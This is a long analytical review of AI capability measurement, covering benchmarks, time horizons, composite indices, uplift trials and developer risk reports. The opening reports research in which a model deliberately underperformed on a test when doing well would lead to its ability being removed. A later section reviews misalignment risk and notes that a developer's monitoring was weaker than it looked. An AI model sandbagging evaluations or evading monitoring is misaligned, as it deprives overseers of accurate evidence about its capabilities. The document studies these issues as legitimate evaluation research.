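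Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this recognition in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Models estimated how likely each one was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary conversations.

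Recognizing a test affects a model's capability score only if the model also acts on that recognition. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a multiplication test with documentation. The model's accuracy was 99% when the documentation presented a high score as desirable, but 34% when it indicated that a high score would lead the developers to remove the model's arithmetic ability.

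A model can deliberately hide most of an ability, but here the researchers gave the models both a sign that they were being tested and a reason to do badly. A typical benchmark gives no such reason, so deliberate failure is a bigger worry for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a high score has consequences, than for a test of school mathematics. These models are also old, and newer ones may recognise tests more easily.

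### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model can also have an ability but use it unreliably, and an average score hides this. Humanity's First Exam, from Kelly and colleagues at Google, measures reliability on questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

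The main measure estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. If *c* of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

Each question scores 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 if fewer are. The family's score is the product of its four question scores, so one wrong answer among the 24 cuts it from 100% to 33%.

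The top five models, which scored 96% to 98% on a single try, averaged 86% on this measure. One might think that small, random errors had simply added up. A model that is right 97% of the time would get five answers in a row with probability

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

if its errors were independent. But the measure requires 16 right answers, and 0.97¹⁶ is only about 0.61. The models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions and always got the others right, asking again would make no difference. With those failures scattered at random among the families, it would get all four questions in a family right 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time. This is close to the measured average. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, is the clearest case, with 97.8% on one try and 97.5% on four tries at the same question.

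Weaker models were more erratic. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question and taking the most common answer can help only with questions the model sometimes gets right.

A missing skill also doesn't explain the failures very well. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question. Models from different companies often failed the same question, so a user who asked one company's model to check another's would often get the same mistake. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused few errors.

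Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. More reasoning did little to fix these errors. A model that misreads a picture can reason carefully and still answer incorrectly. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

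Humanity's First Exam has a construct validity problem of its own. Its designers kept an original question only if at least one of five leading models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the results overstate how often models fail easy questions in general. The designers also kept only originals that at least three of four people had solved. Even so, people working without a calculator got only 90.8% of the remaining originals right, and all of the top 12 models did better on a single try.

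People and models made different mistakes, though. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and were very good at reading text in pictures, which models were weak at. Someone checking a model's work will naturally look hardest at the parts a person would find difficult, and may skip the parts where the model is most likely to be wrong.

### Freelance projects and office work

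Tests built from paid work should measure a model's ability to do that work better than exam questions do. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) consists of projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

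| Date | Best agent's score | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | about 16% | 38 |
| November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, the standard error of the latest score is about 3.2 points, so chance can't explain the rise. Some of it may come from better scaffolds, since the tests of Claude Fable 5 used stronger ones than the original study did. The scores in the table therefore reflect both the models and the software around them.

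This test is also expensive to mark. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models. The judge opens both pieces of work in the proper applications and inspects them as a client would, but the Center concluded that human judges were still necessary.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review this index and two similar tests. They expect higher-scoring agents to be more useful, but point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Deciding what a client needs can be a large part of a designer's job, and an agent given a finished brief doesn't have to do it. Even a score of 100% would therefore not mean that an agent could replace a freelancer.

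In October, Epoch AI tested six models on less tidy work, using 11 tasks based on its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. It marked the results by the standard it applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

This doesn't mean that the models did 65% of the work, because, as Hong and colleagues note, they may have met the easier criteria. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics. The staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Newer models didn't change the overall verdict. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November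 round met the employee standard.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks hides some progress. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If that task had counted equally and scored 100%, the average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. The difference is small, but if a test removes each task once models can do it, its scores will never show that they can do the job.

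### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

Companies that use agents every day have a much larger sample of real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without help, the tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

The average hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

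A model's score also depends on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. An intern who sometimes needs advice can still be useful, so both descriptions could be right, but only the November figure measures work that an agent finishes unaided.

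A simple calculation gives some idea of what these success rates are worth. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher has to start again whenever the attempt fails. At a 46% success rate, the expected time is

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours

which saves about 53 minutes. At 23%, the saving is only 11 minutes. Doubling the success rate therefore makes the agent nearly five times as useful. But if checking takes an hour and a half, the agent wastes time even at 46%. Practical benefits can thus lag behind capability for a while and then grow quickly, with the cost of checking setting the point where that begins.

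### Do horizons from benchmarks match real tasks?

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He compared the companies' 80% horizons with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. He said the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal reports that the companies' horizons are about 9 minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI, so the extrapolated horizons would be roughly 6 hours and 9 hours, respectively.

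Naam estimated those horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, because METR hadn't measured them directly. The estimates are still plausible. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the slopes that METR found for earlier models imply an 80% horizon of 4 to 8 hours. A second comparison is less convincing. Naam puts the 80% horizon of the best models on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This estimate is at least three times the 80% horizon that a 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply, so the extrapolation may account for much of the larger gap.

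The gap remains if the threshold is 50% instead of 80%. On METR's curve, a success rate of 46% on tasks of about three hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours at OpenAI, or about an eighteenth of a working week. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* argues that real work often requires a success rate of 95% or more, which would make the usable horizon even shorter, though it concedes that the right threshold is unclear.

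But the two sets of data may not measure task length in the same way. METR times people who are new to a project. On a few of its own software issues, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, converting them to a newcomer's time would reduce the 33-fold gap to roughly 2- to 7-fold. This adjustment is very rough and based on a small sample, but it could account for most of the gap.

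The standard of success also differs. METR's horizons rest mainly on automatic tests, while an agent at OpenAI has to produce work that a researcher can use. Suppose that half of the work that passes the tests is unusable, as in METR's study of software maintainers. An agent that passes 80% of the tests would then do usable work only 40% of the time. If that share held for tasks of every length, the agent would have no 80% horizon for usable work, because even passing every test would mean doing usable work only 50% of the time.

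Naam's critics also raise the problem of impossible tasks. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or use data it can't open. If 15% of tasks were impossible, the agent would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the slopes METR found, this alone would make the measured 80% horizon 5 to 10 times too short. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but ordinary work still includes them.

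So the two figures aren't quite comparable, and the ratio of 33 doesn't measure the size of METR's error. But Naam is right that a manager who gave an agent a six-hour job based on an extrapolated 80% horizon would see it fail far more than one time in five. According to Faisal, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

### Exaggerated progress or hidden progress?

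One reading of this evidence is that benchmarks exaggerate progress. Their designers need tasks they can mark automatically, so they favor clear-cut problems, which Naam describes as a selection bias. Developers train models on the same kind of problem. Scores then rise fastest on the tests that are least informative about ordinary work, which includes the judgment tasks on which METR still finds models lacking.

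The other reading is that the way people use models hides progress. As agents improve, researchers give them harder work. OpenAI's September report describes agents handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. An invented example shows how a change in the mix can conceal an improvement:

| | Routine tasks | Success | Hard tasks | Success | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
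| June | 80 | 60% | 20 | 5% | 49% |
| October | 50 | 80% | 50 | 20% | 50% |

The agent gets much better at both kinds of task, yet its overall success rate barely changes. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Selection can also make the success rate higher than it would be on all of the researchers' work, because they may not give an agent tasks they expect it to fail.

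There is a strong case that high scores exaggerate how capable models are now, which is a separate question from how fast they are improving. Agents that can complete some week-long tasks in METR's suite fail more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, and none has met Epoch AI's standard for its staff. Differences in how the tasks are timed and marked explain part of this gap, but all of it affects customers.

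There is much less evidence that benchmarks exaggerate the speed of progress. The Remote Labor Index score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, although a percentage that starts near zero can easily multiply. OpenAI's figures allow a better comparison. On METR's curve, going from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length means that the 50% horizon grew by a factor of

((0.46 / 0.54) / (0.23 / 0.77))^(1/*β*)

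where *β* is the slope. For slopes of 0.86 and 0.6, this gives 3.4 and 5.7. Over seven months, the horizon would have doubled every 2.8 to 4 months, which is consistent with METR's latest figure of 3.6.

Naam reaches the opposite conclusion because he looks at the 80% horizon from June to October, which grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predict. Both results could be correct if agents improved mostly on long tasks but kept failing some short ones because of missing information or impossible requests. The 50% horizon would then grow quickly and the 80% horizon slowly. The period is also short, and the mix of tasks may have changed during it.

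An estimate for another company fits the faster picture. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. But METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Naam complains that Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence, so the estimate is weak support for either side.

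A fixed sample of real tasks would be much better evidence. OpenAI could keep a few hundred tasks that its researchers assigned in March, remove the impossible ones, and give the rest to each new model under the same conditions. Researchers who didn't know which model had done the work could then judge whether it was usable. The results would show how much the agents had improved, even if people had started giving them harder work.

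## How can progress be tracked once single tests run out?

The leading AI developers have safety policies that name dangerous capabilities, such as automating AI research, and the precautions that a model with each capability would require. To release a model without those precautions, the developer has to argue that the model lacks the capability. This requires an upper bound on the model's abilities, which a test that the model passes can't provide.

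Anthropic's automated tests had been enough to rule out the relevant research ability in earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of them in February 2026. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said no.

This survey is weak evidence. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The 16 could also all be wrong in the same way, and they worked for the company that wanted to release the model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR gave the survey little weight because of its sample size, its framing and doubts about calibration.

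According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by summer 2026. The company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence.

### A forecast for mid-2027

In early 2026, Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, predicted that if progress continued at its current rate, by mid-2027 there would probably be no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier that could rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models. He doubted that developers could build harder benchmarks fast enough to prevent this.

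Models still fall short on some tests from 2026, such as METR's task of designing useful evaluations. A model that can't do this probably can't run a research lab unaided, so failing the test could remain evidence of a limit for some time. But the best models are already near the threshold, and failing doesn't rule out dangerous abilities that require less judgment, such as finding flaws in software.

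Another objection is that graded scores, which reward results better than an expert's, would keep old benchmarks useful for longer. They would help rank models, but they wouldn't show how high a score has to be before a model is dangerous.

Developers are losing the reassurance they got when a model failed nearly every benchmark task, even with a good scaffold. That reassurance was only partial because, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, benchmarks never strictly ruled anything out.

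Chan's forecast looks right for software and well-defined research tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound. It still judged that the model probably couldn't "fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects lasting several weeks, because the model had occasionally misread nuanced instructions and had chosen poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. Anthropic had also shared a little information about the model's abilities. METR's conclusion therefore depended more on its interpretation of how the model failed than on a score.

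Chan also points out that the search for upper bounds assumes the models are not yet dangerous. If a model is dangerous, a correct measurement won't be reassuring, whatever method is used.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that newer tests can take over as older ones saturate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, applied the method to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. It gives each model a single ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

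score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the LURCH regression. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The higher the slope, the narrower the range of abilities over which the score climbs from near zero to near 100%.

Turning the formula around gives

*C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)) / *α*

Suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, each have a slope of 2, and one model is tested on both. It scores 88% on Easy, which puts its ability 1 unit above Easy's difficulty, and 12% on Hard, which puts its ability 1 unit below Hard's. Hard is therefore 2 units more difficult than Easy, so if Easy's difficulty is set at 0, Hard's is 2.

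Two models can be compared even if they have no test in common. Suppose model A scores 73% on Easy, so its ability is 0.5, and model B scores 27% on Hard, so its ability is 2 − 0.5, or 1.5. B is one unit more able despite its much lower score, and the formula predicts it would get 95% on Easy. In practice, software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the published scores.

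This takes little work, since nobody has to run a new test. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the leading models rose by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI has since changed the scale, moving GPT-5 from 2.7 to 150.

The index is still limited by the ceiling of its hardest benchmarks. With a slope of 2, going from 98% to 99% adds 0.35 units, as much as going from 50% to 67%, so a few mistakes in an answer key can greatly change a top model's index score. The formula gives no finite ability for a model with a perfect score on every benchmark, just as METR could not estimate a horizon for a model that passed every task. The index also shares the other faults of its benchmarks, including developers' training for particular tests.

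### Has progress sped up?

Ho and colleagues hoped the index could give early warning if AI began to speed up its own development. In tests on simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months.

Real data have been harder to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of the index, AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Even with a full year of data, other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

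The estimate also depends on which models are included. Including all developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's recent internal models. With public models alone, he writes, one could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Because the internal models are unreleased, outsiders can't reproduce the most important part of the calculation.

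Gregory Lewis, a contractor with the research group Forethought, raised a deeper objection in August 2026. To say that progress has doubled in speed, one needs a scale with equal units, such as Celsius, where going from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a change as going from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. In the ECI, the S-shaped function determines how many units separate a score of 27% from one of 50%, and other functions would fit the data about as well.

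Lewis considers the choice of function a fairly small problem, because most reasonable functions give a similar overall picture. He worries more about how models and benchmarks evolve together. Designers write tests that separate the current models, and around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, many of the new tests were in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. An index that includes more of these tests gives more weight to what the new models do best. This could make progress appear to speed up in 2024 even if it was steady in some broader sense. METR's time horizons show a similar change at about the same time, but Lewis doesn't count this as independent confirmation, because METR's suite also combines easier, shorter tasks with harder, longer ones.

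Time horizons have a natural unit, but treating equal increases in time as equal gains in capability has odd results. Lewis puts the 50% horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at 293 and 719 minutes. The 426-minute difference is larger than Opus 4.5's whole horizon, so one update to one company's model would count as a bigger advance than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5. A logarithmic scale avoids this result, but on that scale the growth is no longer exponential.

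Lewis argues persuasively against statements such as "twice as capable". His argument is less of a problem for using an index in safety policies, where the order of models is often enough. If a model ranks well below one that people have used for a year without serious harm, that is some reassurance whatever the units are. The argument applies more strongly to the estimate of 1.9, because it compares two rates on a single scale. Lewis's explanation concerns 2024, and no one has shown anything similar for the change in October 2025, but the index alone can't rule it out.

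### Problems that nobody has solved

A list of unsolved problems has no fixed ceiling. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems collects research questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. The first round of First Proof, in February 2026, instead used ten questions from its organizers' own research, which they had answered but not published. They released the answers in encrypted form so that nobody could look them up. OpenAI at first thought that six of its model's answers were probably right, then withdrew one after experts looked more closely.

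Counting how many famous problems have been resolved is a rougher measure, but it needs no organizer. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four, so the recent annual rate is 16 times the record. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the models weren't just settling conjectures that a single example could refute.

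Each problem is a reliable test only until someone publishes a solution. After that, the solution can enter the training text of later models or turn up in a search, and a model that gives the right answer may be repeating what it read. Several models can be compared fairly if they try a new problem on the same day. But next year's models need different problems, and the difficulty of an unsolved problem is unknown until someone solves it. If the best model solves three of ten problems in March and six of another ten in September, either the model is better or the second set was easier.

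The supply of unsolved problems also changes as models solve them. At the recent rate, models would solve the 68 problems left in the top 100 in about 13 months, though these are probably harder than the 32 already solved. Mathematicians will pose new problems, but a problem takes years to become famous, and a solution is less impressive until people have tried hard to find one.

Solving an open mathematics problem puts a strong lower bound on a model's ability, but failing to solve one puts almost no upper bound on it, because the best mathematicians have failed as well. A model that can't settle P versus NP could still be dangerously good at something else. Published successes can't be turned into a success rate unless the whole list of problems was fixed in advance, because readers otherwise don't know how many problems the developer tried without success.

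### Trials with people

An "uplift" trial measures how much AI helps people do something. Researchers randomly decide who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results. The trial doesn't require a test hard enough to challenge the model, because it measures the difference AI makes to people's work.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind with software developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

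A follow-up with newer models suggested that AI now speeds developers up materially, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk having to do the work by hand. This makes the measured speedup too small, and the bias grows as AI becomes more useful. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten two-hour tasks and doesn't affect the rest. The true saving is 5 hours in 20, or 25%. If the developer leaves out three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is 2 hours in 14, or 14%.

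Running agents in parallel causes a separate problem. If a developer has agents working on three tasks at once and each takes two hours from start to finish, the records show three two-hour tasks. The developer has done six hours' worth of work in two hours, but the time per task hasn't changed.

Trials can also measure how much models help people with dangerous tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), 153 people with little experience attempted a set of tasks in a real laboratory, either with language models or with only the internet. Four of those with models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the others (6.6%), a difference that isn't statistically significant.

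The models may still have helped. With groups of this size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the completion rate more than tripled. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The top of that interval is an upper bound of a kind no benchmark gives. It applies only to novices doing those tasks with models from mid-2025. Experts, or novices more skilled at using the models, might get more out of them, and stronger models had come out before the results did.

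### Asking people who should know

Surveys are much faster. METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, though METR sees reasons to doubt the size of the effect. One good reason is that developers in its first trial misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by about 40 percentage points, immediately after doing it.

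Specialists' forecasts, by contrast, have tended to be too low. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative", because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. By November, the best models had reached about a working week, the edge of what she had thought likely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another well-informed researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

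People who use AI have overestimated how much it helps them, while people who forecast AI have underestimated how quickly it improves. Neither error is certain to recur, and a larger survey with better questions would be better evidence than asking 16 colleagues. But a safety case may rely on specialists' belief that a model can't yet do something, and beliefs of that kind have recently been wrong.

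### Assessment from the inside

Outside evaluators can learn more if a developer shows them its internal evidence. METR tried this in a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside these companies might operate outside human control.

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report was a smaller exercise. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and didn't test the models. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

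Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version also included examples, missing from the public one, that suggested Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

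The review could therefore check whether Anthropic's published argument matched its private one and whether the argument was coherent, but not whether the underlying data were right or complete. Its central judgment also depends on measuring the model's limits. If a model is safe mainly because of what it can't do, somebody has to demonstrate those limits, and METR had been unable to find an upper bound for Mythos 5 with its hardest software tasks.

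The study of acceleration at Anthropic went much further. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR had no unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR could still rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, which it could hardly have done from outside.

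Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report also revealed a difference in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public version gave readers little reason to suspect that the figure was so close to 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

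The public still has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. News coverage can also omit limits on the findings. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, but AP (2026) reported without that qualification that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

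*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic worry, that talk of auditing is premature. Financial auditors apply settled standards to standard claims. Cotra argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make claims that outsiders can clearly verify or refute. Giving evaluators more access wouldn't by itself supply the missing methods.

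### Speed, cost and upper bounds

| Method | Speed | Main cost | Ceiling | Upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | Days, once scores exist | Little beyond the original tests | Set by its hardest benchmarks | Only while models fail those benchmarks |
| Unsolved problems | Unpredictable | Finding problems and checking answers | None in sight | No |
| Trials with people | Months | Participants' time, sometimes a laboratory | None fixed | Yes, for the people, tasks and models tested |
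| Surveys and forecasts | Days to weeks | Little | None | Only as an opinion |
| Inside assessment | Weeks to months | Skilled staff and the developer's cooperation | Set by access and methods | A judgment that others may be unable to check |

The 11-week inside assessment took about 28 person-weeks, roughly a third of the specialist time needed to set human baselines for 50 new 32-hour tasks. Such assessments are possible only if the developer is willing to be examined.

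Trials give the clearest upper bounds, but they come late. The biology results appeared about seven months after the models they tested. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow almost fourfold in that time. A developer that wants to rely on such a trial for a new model therefore needs a bound well below the danger level, and has to estimate how much of that margin the new model has used up. That estimate requires another measurement, such as a composite index, but a gain in index points doesn't show how likely a novice is to succeed in a laboratory.
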